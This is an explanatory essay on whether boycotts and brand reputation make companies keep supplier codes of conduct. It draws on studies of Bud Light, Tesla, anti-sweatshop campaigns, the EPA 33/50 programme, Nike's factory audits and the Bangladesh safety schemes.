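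That estimate depends on an assumption about how many cars Tesla would otherwise have sold. Its sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties before October 2022, and one of the two main methods assumes that this trend would have continued, which implies sales of around a million cars a year. Analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical because Tesla's best year in the United States was about 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales. Even half the estimated loss would be very large.

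None of these companies had broken a code. Their customers were reacting to politics, and the words or actions that offended them were public from the start, so no inspector or journalist had to uncover anything. The losses at Bud Light and Tesla show how much consumers can damage a brand, but a breach of a code in a distant factory is unlikely to provoke as many consumers.

The table below applies each measured change to the invented shoe company, which earns $400 million a year from its shoes before paying $10 million for its code. The last column gives the chance of exposure, *p*, above which keeping the code would be profitable. Researchers did not report how long the fall in sales from the sweatshop campaigns lasted, so the table assumes it lasted a year.

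| Episode | Change in sales or earnings | Loss to the shoe company (*L*) | Code pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goya, 2020 | 22% rise for two weeks | None | Never pays |
| Everyday bad news | 3% fall for six weeks | $1.4 million | Never pays |
| BP stations, 2010 | 11% fall for five months | $18 million | 56% |
| Sweatshop campaigns, 1990s | 4.7% fall for a year | $19 million | 53% |
| Bud Light, 2023 | 30% fall for eight months | $80 million | 12.5% |
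| Tesla, 2022–2025 | 40% fall for 31 months | $413 million | 2.4% |

How long customers stay away matters as much as how many leave. A 5 per cent fall in sales that lasted six weeks would cost the shoe company little more than $2 million, so it would ignore its code even if exposure were certain. A broken code is most likely to lead to an everyday scandal, which by Dube and colleagues' figures costs far too little to make a firm keep its code. By Duan, Li and Michaely's figures it might cost enough, since a permanent loss of even 1 per cent of sales would cost the company $4 million a year.

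### Press coverage and reputation

It is puzzling that companies give in to so many boycotts if most cost them so little. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called for a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would raise its budgeted spending with minority businesses by 35 per cent.

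Brayden King, a professor of management, thinks companies that give in to boycotts are mainly protecting their reputation. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he used newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to examine which companies conceded. They were most likely to do so when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. Falling sales before the boycott also made them more willing to concede. In *Do Boycotts Work*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King says the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. This is partly because shoppers stick to their habits and partly because the boycotters may never have been customers, as with animal-rights activists who bought little fried chicken before boycotting KFC.

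King's 2011 study looked separately at how a boycott affected the target's share price and how much national press coverage the boycott received. Demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and the backing of an established organisation brought more coverage but did not affect the share price. Companies with high reputation rankings were initially protected from a fall in share price but attracted more coverage. This fits what happened to BP, whose green image reduced its losses at petrol stations but had also spurred activists to demand that it live up to that image.

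The sales evidence supports part of King's explanation. Dube and colleagues found an average fall in visits only when national or global media covered the bad news. Losses at BP stations were greatest in May and June 2010, when Google searches for "oil spill" also peaked. But fleet-card drivers were still buying less from BP in December, long after most people had stopped searching, so attention may start a loss but not be needed to sustain it.

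Coverage can also be a poor guide to sales. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line* (2023) notes that media outlets published more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, of which only 18 mentioned the campaign to support it. Anyone following the news would have expected Goya's sales to fall sharply, but they rose. Managers who have to respond before the sales figures arrive may give in to avoid a loss that would never have come. If so, a boycott can enforce a code through fear even where the real *L* is small, although managers who study the record should become less fearful. King has suggested that companies might do better to wait.

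A fall in the share price may not be a separate reason to give in. If the shoe company were worth $2 billion on the stock market, a fall of 1.5 per cent would cost its owners $30 million, or three years' spending on the code. But investors may be selling because they expect sales to fall, in which case adding this figure to *L* would count the same loss twice. And if the price recovers, only those who sold in the meantime lose money.

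There are further reasons for caution about the reputational explanation. The sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s did only modest damage to companies' good reputations and barely changed how they ranked against one another, according to Economic Sociology & Political Economy. King's data also come from newspapers, so they omit boycotts that no newspaper mentioned. Large, well-known companies may attract reporters and also have other reasons to settle, such as bigger budgets. Coverage plausibly leads to concessions, but it may not be the cause in every case.

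### When the loss is large

A boycott does the most harm when customers can switch brands without giving anything up. Jura Liaukonyte told MPR News that the Goya boycott worked best on products such as beans, which other companies also sell, and less well on Goya's adobo seasoning, which is harder to replace (*Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion, but such boycotts are often*, 2023). Light beers taste so alike that drinkers struggle to tell them apart. Petrol is just as easy to replace if there is another station nearby.

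Boycotts also work better when other people can see what someone buys. Among people who had drunk Bud Light before the controversy, social drinkers were more likely to give it up than those who mostly drank at home. Other people see a family's car every day but rarely know which brand of beans the family eats. By this reasoning, a shoe with a large logo is more exposed to a boycott than a plain one from the same factory, and a company that sells bed sheets may have little to fear even if its brand is well known.

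Shoppers need to know which company to avoid, and King found that the most successful boycotts tend to concentrate on a single, high-profile one. Bud Light drinkers had one brand to drop and could be sure that Coors had not run the same promotion. By contrast, Bartley said that nearly all the large clothing firms of the 1990s could credibly have been accused of benefiting from sweatshops, so a shopper who abandoned one brand over its factories might well have bought the next shirt from a company with similar factories.

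Finally, the story has to stay in the news. Liaukonyte said the earlier boycotts she had studied followed a single news cycle that rose and faded within two to three weeks. Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch, helped keep the story in the news. According to the trade magazine Brauwelt, the company put the managers responsible on leave and its chief executive issued an ambiguous apology. The apology did not win over the other side either, and Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) gives it as the reason Bud Light, unlike Goya, had no rush of supporters.

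Shirts are easy to replace and often carry a visible logo, which exposes clothing brands to boycotts and bad publicity. But competitors tend to have similar factories, and a breach at one factory may produce a single news story about a place that few readers have heard of. A brand is likely to lose a lot only if campaigners single it out and keep giving reporters something new to write about.

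## Which firms activists target and which firms sign

In the 1990s, American anti-sweatshop campaigners targeted about a quarter of the country's large clothing and shoe companies. In *Shaming the Corporation* (2014), Bartley and Child asked how the campaigners chose. They followed 151 companies, searching two trade journals for reports of protests, leafleting and lawsuits over working conditions. Newspapers would have given a less complete record, since in 1994 the *New York Times* and eight other papers covered campaigns against only a quarter of the companies that Bartley and Child identified as targets.

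Campaigners targeted 40 of the companies (26.5 per cent) at least once, and most of those in more than one year. The risk differed greatly between companies, but if it had been the same for every company in every year, one not yet targeted would have had about a 4 per cent chance of becoming a target in the next year. The invented shoe company keeps its code only if its chance of exposure is above 25 per cent, so it would not keep it at 4 per cent.

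### What made a clothing company a target

Larger companies were more likely to be targeted. Among companies of equal size, the odds of being targeted were nearly 20 times as high for branded marketers such as Nike as for general retailers such as Sears. If a general retailer had a 5 per cent chance of being targeted in a given year, a similar branded marketer would have about a 50 per cent chance. Specialty retailers, which sell mainly clothes or shoes, had more than three times the odds of general retailers. Brand owners that ran some of their own factories were no more likely to be targeted than general retailers.

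The extra risk to branded marketers shrank but did not disappear once Bartley and Child took account of advertising and reputation. Companies with very large advertising budgets or notably successful branding had more than twice the odds of being targeted, and a good reputation in business raised the odds by a factor of nearly 2.5. The reputation scores came from *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, directors and analysts, who thought well of Liz Claiborne and badly of Kmart and Fruit of the Loom. All three companies were well known, so the scores measured something other than fame. The survey did not include shoppers, so it is uncertain whether campaigners were counting on consumers or on embarrassment among business peers.

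Bartley told Ohio State University that a large company with both a prominent brand image and a good reputation was almost certain to become a target. Activists almost never targeted smaller companies with little advertising, no special reputation and no charitable foundation. One of these was United Retail Group, which bought from suppliers in China, Indonesia and India.

Producing mostly abroad did not generally raise a company's risk of being targeted. Neither did having a charitable foundation or being listed in an index of socially responsible shares, although campaigners might be expected to prefer companies whose conduct contradicts their public image. One exception was Phillips-Van Heusen, a clothing company whose chief executive sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. It faced a campaign in support of a union at its factory in Guatemala. The union had some early success, and in 1999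 the company closed the factory. Neither measure of social responsibility recorded whether a company had published a code, so the study does not show whether signing one makes a campaign more likely.

### Contact with shoppers and investment in image

Fear of consumers does not fully explain which firms activists targeted. Investment in image attracted campaigners, but direct contact with consumers did not by itself. General retailers were among the least likely targets for their size, even though they meet shoppers every day and protesters can hand out leaflets in their car parks. The five largest, including Wal-Mart and Sears, ran no extra risk beyond what their size would predict.

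Campaigners scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its suppliers in Central America but never targeted Tultex, a company that sold sportswear under its own brand. Tultex had shirts sewn in a dark, cramped factory in Aguascalientes, Mexico. A nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne had similar wages, hours and piece rates, and also recruited young women. Tultex had spent little on building its brand's image, and the business community did not think highly of the company. It was also in financial trouble and filed for bankruptcy in 1999, so image may not be the only reason campaigners ignored it.

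Bartley says in Stanford Social Innovation Review that naming and shaming works only on "shamable" companies. A company makes a poor target if few people know it, it has little standing in business, and it has never promised to improve the world. King adds in the same article that activists therefore sometimes ignore the worst companies.

Bartley and Child suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that contact with consumers matters more when consumers are the ones harmed. Campaigners against genetically modified food made supermarkets key targets, and civil-rights boycotts hit shops that depended on local customers. Shoppers who fear for their own health need only know which shop sells the product, but campaigners may need a brand that already means something to shoppers to make them care about a seamstress in Honduras. If Bartley and Child are right, a code on food safety could bind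 a supermarket chain without a strong brand, while a code on factory wages would not.

Alternatively, campaigners may have chosen branded marketers because these companies behaved worse. Bartley suspects that they squeezed their suppliers harder than others to keep more money for design and marketing. He and Child had no direct measure of conditions in each company's factories, so they could not rule this out. The reason campaigners choose a company matters to the brand argument. If they choose by image and can find something wrong in almost any supply chain, a famous company may become a target whether or not it has improved its factories, which leaves it little reason to keep its code.

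The study also compares only strong brands with weak ones, because all 151 companies owned a brand. It therefore supports the first half of the claim, that some firms have more to fear than others, but offers no direct evidence about firms without consumer brands, such as contract factories or cotton farms. Owning a brand does not by itself make a company a target, since nearly three-quarters of these companies were never targeted.

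### Who joined the 33/50 programme

A list of activists' targets shows which firms have reason to be afraid, but not which firms sign codes. There is a better record of signing for the 33/50 programme, the American scheme for cutting toxic releases in which Sam and Innes studied the threat of boycotts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew which companies had joined, and federal law required participants and non-participants alike to report their releases.

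The EPA's 33/50 programme was named after its goals, which were to cut national releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined could set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. In its final report, the EPA (1999) counted 10,167 eligible companies, of which it had invited about 7,500. In all, 1,294 joined. They made up 13 per cent of the eligible companies but had produced more than 60 per cent of the 1988 releases.

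*Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (Arora and Cason, 1996) found that large firms with the greatest releases were the most likely to join. This may be partly because the EPA invited the roughly 500 biggest polluters first and followed up with them most. Of those, 64 per cent joined, compared with less than 14 per cent of the companies it invited later.

Arora and Cason also found more joining in industries with greater consumer contact, which seems to support the brand argument. But they used an industry's advertising spending to measure consumer contact, as they explained in the magazine Resources, and the clothing study suggests that the two should be treated separately. Sam and Innes instead recorded whether each company sold goods directly to final consumers. About 66 per cent of the joiners in their sample did, compared with 63 per cent of the others, and selling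 to consumers had no significant effect on joining once they allowed for other factors. Both results could be right if joining depends on spending on image. However, Arora and Cason measured advertising for whole industries, and industries that advertise heavily may also differ in other ways that affect joining.

Consumers could hardly have rewarded the companies that joined, because even a researcher needed some effort to obtain their names. The evidence that boycott risk affected joining was also weak. Sam and Innes included boycott risk in two models, and its effect was only weakly significant in one and not statistically significant in the other. Past enforcement actions were a better predictor. In the two years before the programme, 42 per cent of the joiners had faced an enforcement action under the air pollution law, compared with 10 per cent of the companies that stayed out. Much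 of this gap arose because the joiners were larger, but after adjusting for size and other differences, Sam and Innes estimated that a past enforcement action raised a company's chance of joining by 12 percentage points.

It is less clear that joining brought the leniency that Sam and Innes reported. Arora and Cason found no sign of favours in 1993, when eight of the 23 companies fined under the main law on toxic substances were programme members, and those eight received the highest fines. Twenty-three fines are too few to settle the question, and a company might join hoping for leniency but not receive it.

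Mandatory reporting gave companies another reason to act. After the first figures on toxic releases came out, citizen groups paid for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that named the ten biggest corporate polluters of air, water and land. Companies that featured prominently in it promptly went to the EPA and promised to improve. The chemical company Monsanto had already pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 per cent by the end of 1992, after discovering that it was one of the largest polluters. The law made companies publish the evidence themselves, and this kind of publicity can reach even polluters that shoppers don't know.

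### Whether joining reduced pollution

Releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. The EPA gave most of the credit to the companies that joined. It reported changes in releases separately for companies that met their pledges, those that missed them, those whose pledges were too vague or unusual to check against the 1988 figures, and those that never joined.

| Companies | Number | Change 1988–90, before the programme | Change 1990–95 | Total change 1988–95 |
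|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined and met pledge | 593 | −22% | −65% | −73% |
| Joined and missed pledge | 186 | −15% | +1% | −14% |
| Joined, pledge not checkable | 515 | −17% | −49% | −58% |
| Did not join | 8,873 | −7% | −36% | −40% |

Joiners as a group cut their releases by 64 per cent, against 40 per cent for the others. But they were already cutting faster before the programme existed, as would be expected if such firms were more likely to join. Some of the cuts also came from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which required countries to phase out two of the chemicals. One of these accounted for a fifth of the total reduction by 1996, though releases of the remaining chemicals still fell by half. The figures are uncertain as well. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, warned in *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed* that reported cuts in waste could come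 from lower production or new ways of estimating it.

Researchers who tried to correct for selection got very different results. Sam and Innes first estimated how likely each company was to join, given its size, industry and record. A company that joined despite a low estimated likelihood probably had some unrecorded reason, and they allowed for that reason also affecting its pollution. After this correction, they still found that joining had cut releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in 1992, the first full year. That is fast for companies that were supposed to be redesigning their production, although some may have had easy reductions to make.

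Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied individual plants and found no effect. They compared 126 plants that had made their own commitments with the rest of the 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined, correcting for which companies had joined and which plants had then committed. Even before this correction, the two groups had made similar cuts between 1991 and 1995, of 46 and 43 per cent.

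This comparison would not show the programme's effect if a company joined and then cleaned up all its plants, because the plants without a commitment would improve as well. Bi and Khanna, who also included plants of companies that had stayed out, found that committed plants cut their releases. But the choice of comparison cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Gamper-Rabindran counted every plant of a joining company as a participant and, like Vidovic and Khanna, found no reduction.

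The largest estimates come from Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*. Using about 20,000 plants, they found that joiners cut their releases by as much as 66 per cent during the programme and by a further 20 to 30 per cent between its end and 2013. They began by comparing the change at companies that joined with the change at those that didn't. This comparison removes any constant difference between the two groups, but it can mislead if one group was already improving faster, as the EPA's figures suggest.

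In *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (2017), McGuire, Hoang and Prakash dealt with selection by using the order of the invitations. The EPA chose whom to invite first by the parent company's total releases, not by the intentions of each plant's manager, so an early invitation led some plants to join for reasons that had little to do with the plants themselves. The method fails if heavily polluting parents were going to clean up anyway, perhaps because of bad publicity. The researchers tried to guard against this by adjusting for the parent's 1990 releases.

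They found that joining the programme changed what plants did, but not quite as the EPA had hoped. The agency most wanted companies to avoid creating waste, as the industrial manufacturer Eaton planned to do by replacing the toxic solvents it used to clean metal parts. Joiners did more of this while the programme lasted, but the strongest effect was on treatment, which means destroying or stabilising a chemical after the plant has produced it. The EPA ranked treatment below prevention, recycling and burning waste for energy, but the programme counted all cuts equally, so these companies were complying with it.

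Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that joining a programme earns a company goodwill but also draws attention to its record. A big polluter that joins and does nothing risks being accused of greenwashing, while a small one can gain the goodwill without its inaction being noticed. They estimate that, among plants that joined in 1991, those above a certain level of emissions released 55 per cent less than they would have outside the programme, while those below it released more than twice what they would have. The average effect across both kinds of plant could therefore be large, small or close to zero, depending on the mix.

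The finding about small polluters is less certain. When Zhang and Khanna included plants that had joined after 1991, small polluters no longer increased their emissions, although they still cut them far less than big polluters did. According to Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*, the published version of the study covers 8,670 plants and again finds cuts relative to non-participants only among major polluters. If scrutiny explains the difference, it depended on how much a company polluted, which the public could look up, and a company could attract it without a famous brand.

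### Pledges that companies kept and missed

Of the 779 joiners whose pledges the EPA could check, 76 per cent met them. That rate is high for pledges with no penalty, but the companies had set their own targets, and a company that used one of the banned ozone-destroying chemicals could have met its target just by obeying the law. The 186 companies that missed their pledges released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990, and over the whole period they did much worse than companies that had never joined. A customer who assumed that these members were cleaner than other companies would have been wrong. The EPA could not check the pledges of the other 515 joiners, two-fifths of the total.

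Arora and Cason's result about advertising concerns only the decision to join, so it does not show whether heavily advertised companies kept their pledges more or less often than other members. Sam and Innes came closest to testing this. They found that companies selling to final consumers cut their releases no more than companies selling to other businesses, but they did not look separately at companies that spent heavily on their image, the kind that sweatshop campaigners had preferred to attack.

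## What codes change in the factories that supply branded firms

The EPA could check its 33/50 programme against pollution figures that companies had to report by law. A clothing company has no such figures for the contract factories that sew its shirts, so it has to send someone to inspect them. Usually, the company writes a code, the supplier signs it, an auditor visits the factory and scores it, and the company considers the score when it places its next orders. If any of these steps fails, the code may change nothing for the workers.

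### Writing and signing the code

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) examines how Nike set and enforced labor standards for its suppliers, using audit records the company gave the researchers. Nike at first refused any responsibility for workers it did not employ. In 1992 it wrote a code of conduct, which every supplier must sign and post in the factory. Nike also inspected new factories before buying from them, and in 2004 it approved only 57 per cent.

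The brand argument implies that companies take these steps because they fear consumers. Seidman (2008), in *Transnational Labour Campaigns*, doubts that this fear is enough to make them accept outside monitors. She compared three schemes: the Sullivan Principles for American companies in South Africa under apartheid, the Rugmark label for Indian carpets made without child labour, and COVERCO, a group that inspects clothing factories in Guatemala. In each case, companies agreed to monitoring when importing countries seemed likely to restrict trade. Indian carpet exporters had said that giving up child weavers would be suicide for the industry, but they changed their minds when Germany and the United States considered banning goods made by children. Seidman chose schemes that others had praised, so they may not be typical. The politicians considering trade restrictions were also responding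 to activists. Still, the threat was to close a whole market, which affects an exporter whether or not shoppers know its name.

### What auditors see

Nike had more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and 90 staff to check on them. Its most thorough audit covered over 80 items and took 48 hours over several days. Nike told the factory in advance, which gave managers time to clear the fire exits and put their papers in order. Inspectors from the Fair Labor Association, a body that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, came unannounced, but they visited only 5 per cent of the factories each year.

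Auditors rely heavily on documents that factories can falsify. Chan (2003), in *The Anti-Sweatshop Movement And Asian Factories*, reported that suppliers frequently doctored their records to appear to obey minimum wage and working hours laws. Managers may also coach workers on what to tell an inspector. One way around this is to interview workers away from the factory, after their shift and without warning. Niklas Egels-Zandén did so at nine Chinese toy factories in 2004 and found little or no improvement from the retailers' codes. When he repeated the study in 2009, conditions had improved. Factories that deceive their auditors at first may therefore still change later.

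An auditor can also miss work done outside the factory being audited. In October 2007 an exposé revealed that one of Gap's Indian suppliers had used ten-year-olds to make clothes for the Christmas season. Gap, which already had a code, promised to pay monitors to check subcontractors. In the Indian carpet industry, the looms are in thousands of village sheds, and no inspector could visit them all regularly.

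Seidman points out that independent monitors also face a difficulty because they depend on employers for access to the workplace and often for money. The accountancy firm that graded companies under the Sullivan Principles relied largely on the companies' own figures and made little effort to verify them.

Nike's records contain two measures of its factories, which give different results. On the thorough audit, first scores averaged 65 out of 100 and ranged from 20 to 90. Among the 117 factories that had a second such audit, the average rose from 64 to 70. Nike's local compliance managers also graded each supplier from A to D, based on every audit and visit. Of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 22 per cent improved, 42 per cent stayed the same and 36 per cent got worse.

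Locke and colleagues suggest that suppliers learned to score well on the audit by preparing their documents, while Nike's local managers could see conditions on the factory floor. Nike was also becoming more demanding, so some of the managers' grades may have fallen because of stricter marking. Either way, a rising audit score is weak evidence that working conditions in a factory have improved.

Audit scores partly reflect conditions that have little to do with the brand. Factories in the Americas averaged 77 on their first audit and those in South Asia 58, and scores were generally higher in countries where the rule of law was stronger. Other things being equal, a factory that worked only for Nike scored 4 to 9 points lower than one that made almost nothing for it. This is unexpected, because in the invented shoe example a customer needed to take a large share of the output before its threat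 to leave could make compliance profitable. Locke and colleagues think that several brands inspecting the same factory may reinforce one another. Another possibility is that a large share gives a customer power only if it is prepared to leave.

### Whether orders follow the score

In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke (2018) tested whether retailers buy more from factories that pass their audits. They used the records of a sourcing agent, a company that finds and inspects factories for retailers. The records covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries between 2009 and 2012. In 2012 the compliant factories received 64 per cent more orders by value than the others. But the compliant factories were also larger, delivered more punctually and made better goods, so retailers might have preferred them anyway.

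Distelhorst and Locke compared each factory with itself in other years to remove differences between factories. When a factory became compliant, its orders rose by about 4 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 7 per cent. The effect was statistically significant only in clothing, the industry that activists had targeted most, and not in home furnishings, toys or cookware. This is some of the better evidence for the brand argument, although industries can differ in many ways besides their history of campaigns.

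A rise of 4 per cent is a small reward if it comes as extra volume. Suppose a factory has orders of $1 million and a profit margin of 2 per cent, and so earns $20,000. If customers buy 4 per cent more garments at the same price, it earns another $800, from which it must pay for compliance. If they instead pay 4 per cent more for the same garments, it earns another $40,000. The agent's records did not separate price from quantity. For comparison, the Fair Wear Foundation, which monitors clothing factories, estimated that paying a living wage in China and Vietnam would add 2 to 12 per cent to the price of a garment. Auditors rated factories compliant in only 28 per cent of the yearly records, so most factories evidently found the reward too small or could not meet the standard.

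One retailer with a strong reputation for looking after its suppliers' workers did not offer even this reward. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, matched the retailer's factory audits with its purchase orders. The retailer persuaded some factories to improve and dropped the worst, but it did not buy more from those that improved. If anything, orders grew at factories where standards had fallen, though these were not noticeably cheaper. The retailer's relationships with its suppliers were too inflexible for it to move orders in response to an audit.

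A buyer's threat to drop suppliers can improve compliance without any reward. Distelhorst and Amengual, in *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, studied Gap before and after it began threatening to drop its lowest-scoring suppliers. Before the threat, a failing grade led to no improvement. Afterwards, failing suppliers improved markedly, especially those with many competitors in their product category and those that had worked with Gap for a long time. This fits the idea that an unbranded factory keeps a code when its buyer can take away something valuable. But the study relies on auditors' measures of compliance, so some of the improvement may be better paperwork.

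Buyers can also undermine their codes by demanding low prices. According to Chan, suppliers rather than brands paid for the improvements and felt financial pressure as a result. A company's compliance officers usually have less say over where an order goes than its purchasing staff, who want low prices and on-time delivery. The toymaker Mattel at first shared the cost of its code with suppliers, and conditions improved sharply. After three years, Mattel's commitment began to decline because it was spending far more on compliance than its competitors.

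In *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains*, Anner, Bair and Blasi (2012) consider this pressure on prices a root cause of bad conditions. The inflation-adjusted price that American importers paid for a square metre of clothing fell by 48 per cent between 1989 and 2010. Over the same years, the average score for workers' rights in the 20 countries that exported most clothing to the United States fell from 1.33 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. These declines do not prove that one caused the other, and part of the price fall came from a shift to cheaper countries. Anner and colleagues also point to an earlier remedy. For much of the twentieth century, American garment unions made clothing companies sign agreements to pay their contractors a fair price, keep steady relationships with them and take direct responsibility for some labour costs. Conditions improved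 dramatically under these agreements, which bound the buyers, whereas modern codes mostly bind the suppliers.

### Wages in Indonesia in the 1990s

Audits are a poor guide to what happens in a factory, but government surveys also record wages. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, used Indonesian data to measure how the campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok affected wages. They compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and districts with that at similar plants elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began.

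The comparison needs care because Indonesia was raising its minimum wage at the same time, under pressure from the United States government. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, give average yearly wages for production workers, in 1996 dollars:

| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of clothing, textiles and footwear | $623 | $886 | 42% |
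| Foreign-owned plants in the same industries | $756 | $967 | 28% |
| Domestic plants in the same industries | $459 | $613 | 34% |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | 10% |
| Foreign-owned plants in other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | 7% |
| Domestic plants in other industries | $483 | $661 | 37% |

Exporters of clothing and footwear raised wages much faster than other exporters, but they had also paid less to begin with, so a higher minimum wage would have affected them more. Harrison and Scorse therefore compared foreign-owned and exporting clothing and footwear plants in the districts where activists concentrated with the same kinds of plants elsewhere. They estimate that the campaigns raised real wages for unskilled workers in the targeted districts by an additional 20 to 25 per cent between 1990 and 1996. Skilled workers, about whom the activists had not complained, gained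 nothing extra.

Their working paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), reports that real wages at targeted plants rose by 50 per cent, but this figure combines the effects of the campaigns and the higher minimum wage. The minimum wage alone accounted for about 25 per cent according to the main text of the 2005 article, and 35 per cent according to its conclusion.

Plants targeted by the campaigns invested less and made smaller profits, and small ones were more likely to close. Yet Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment, because the surviving plants took on more workers. The higher minimum wage, by contrast, reduced unskilled employment in manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. Clothing and shoe factories benefited from growing demand, and wages were a tiny part of the final price. In 1998, factory labour made up about 4 per cent of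 the cost of a $90 Nike shoe.

This is the strongest evidence that pressure on famous brands can benefit workers at unbranded factories. The wage figures come from a compulsory government survey rather than documents that managers prepared for Nike, and so many plants reported paying less than the legal minimum that widespread exaggeration seems unlikely. But the study measures the effect of campaigns, not codes. Nike had a code in every district for most of the period, while the extra gains came where activists were watching. The data also end in 1996, before the Asian financial crisis, and by 2005 Nike and other foreign firms had begun moving production to other low-wage countries. Harrison and Scorse expected campaigns to work less well in industries with small profit margins and no recognisable brands, although they did not study any such industries.

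### Why safety improves more often than union rights

In *Navigating corporate responsibility in global supply chains using codes of conduct*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Vandenbroucke (2025) reviewed 33 studies of whether codes improve suppliers' working conditions. Ten found at most a marginal improvement. Five found that codes were effective overall, though with reservations, and most of the rest found that the result depended on the factory, the buyer or the country. Eight studies found better health and safety. No study found that codes had strengthened freedom of association, though several looked for this effect.

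The 33 studies are not fully independent, because some researchers published more than one paper on the same factories. Sixteen of the studies used audit reports, which have all the weaknesses found in Nike's records. But suppliers have an incentive to make their audits look good, so the use of audit reports should, if anything, make the finding of little progress on union rights more convincing.

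Some researchers distinguish outcome standards, such as safe machinery or a minimum wage, from process rights, such as the right to bargain collectively or to work without discrimination. An auditor can count fire extinguishers in an afternoon, and a manager can buy more before the next visit. The auditor will find it much harder to observe whether workers could form a union without losing their jobs. Unions also give workers power to ask for more later, so owners have more reason to resist them. Suppliers also cannot override the law in China, which restricts collective bargaining, or in Vietnam, where in practice there was only one recognised union.

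Even outcome standards do not all improve. Vandenbroucke's tally includes three studies that found wage gains, one of which found only that workers became more likely to receive the legal minimum. It includes none that found shorter working hours, although the text of the review lists hours among the standards that improve. Buyers often cause overtime directly, for instance by changing an order late but keeping the delivery date.

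Unions may make the rest of a code work. In one study that Vandenbroucke describes, suppliers with a union improved their audit scores 20 per cent faster than those without. This could be because better-run factories are more willing to tolerate unions, but union members are also in the factory every day, while an auditor comes once or twice a year. If codes cannot protect unions, they may lack the cheapest way to enforce their other rules.

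Consumers are unlikely to correct this imbalance. Seidman observes that international campaigns usually succeed with stories of physical harm to vulnerable people, such as kidnapped child weavers, and not with ordinary complaints about forced overtime. American shoppers also valued a label against child labour well above one about unions. A brand protecting itself against the most damaging story will therefore spend first on preventing child labour and building collapses.

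### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Many big buyers were already auditing their suppliers in the country. After the disaster, Western companies set up two joint schemes to make factories safer.

After the Rana Plaza disaster, European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with labour unions. Joining was voluntary, but members accepted legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to join because of the arbitration clause and the unions' involvement, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its 29 members included Gap, Walmart and Sears. The disaster drew general retailers into these programmes, though campaigners had been less likely to target them than branded marketers of the same size. It even drew in companies few shoppers would recognise, such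 as Intradeco Apparel and Public Clothing Company.

The Accord and the Alliance differed in how they could enforce a buyer's promises. Alliance members had made their promises mainly to other buyers, whereas unions in the Accord could rely on arbitration and did not have to persuade shoppers to stop buying. In terms of the earlier inequality, the Accord could raise both the chance that somebody would pursue a breach and how much a company stood to lose from one, even if the company had no famous name.

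The scheme was voluntary for the Alliance's members, but their suppliers had little choice about complying. A supplier that failed to make the required repairs or train its workers lost the business of all 29 members at once. A single brand that buys a tenth of a factory's output cannot make a comparable threat. The Alliance covered between 600 and 700 factories with 1.21 million workers, and it suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

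The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018. Twenty-two of its members joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023. Companies and unions replaced the Accord with the International Accord in 2021 and renewed it in 2023, keeping it legally binding.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, ran a randomised trial with the Alliance. Random assignment avoids the selection problem that weakens most studies of codes. After the collapse, Bangladesh had required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce the law. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its own suppliers.

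Boudreau studied 84 of these factories, with nearly 92,000 workers, and randomly chose 41 to start the programme at once while the other 43 waited. The Alliance gave committee members two days of training and then monitored the committees closely for six months. A factory had to send evidence within two or three days of each required activity, such as a risk assessment, and risked suspension if it repeatedly failed to do so.

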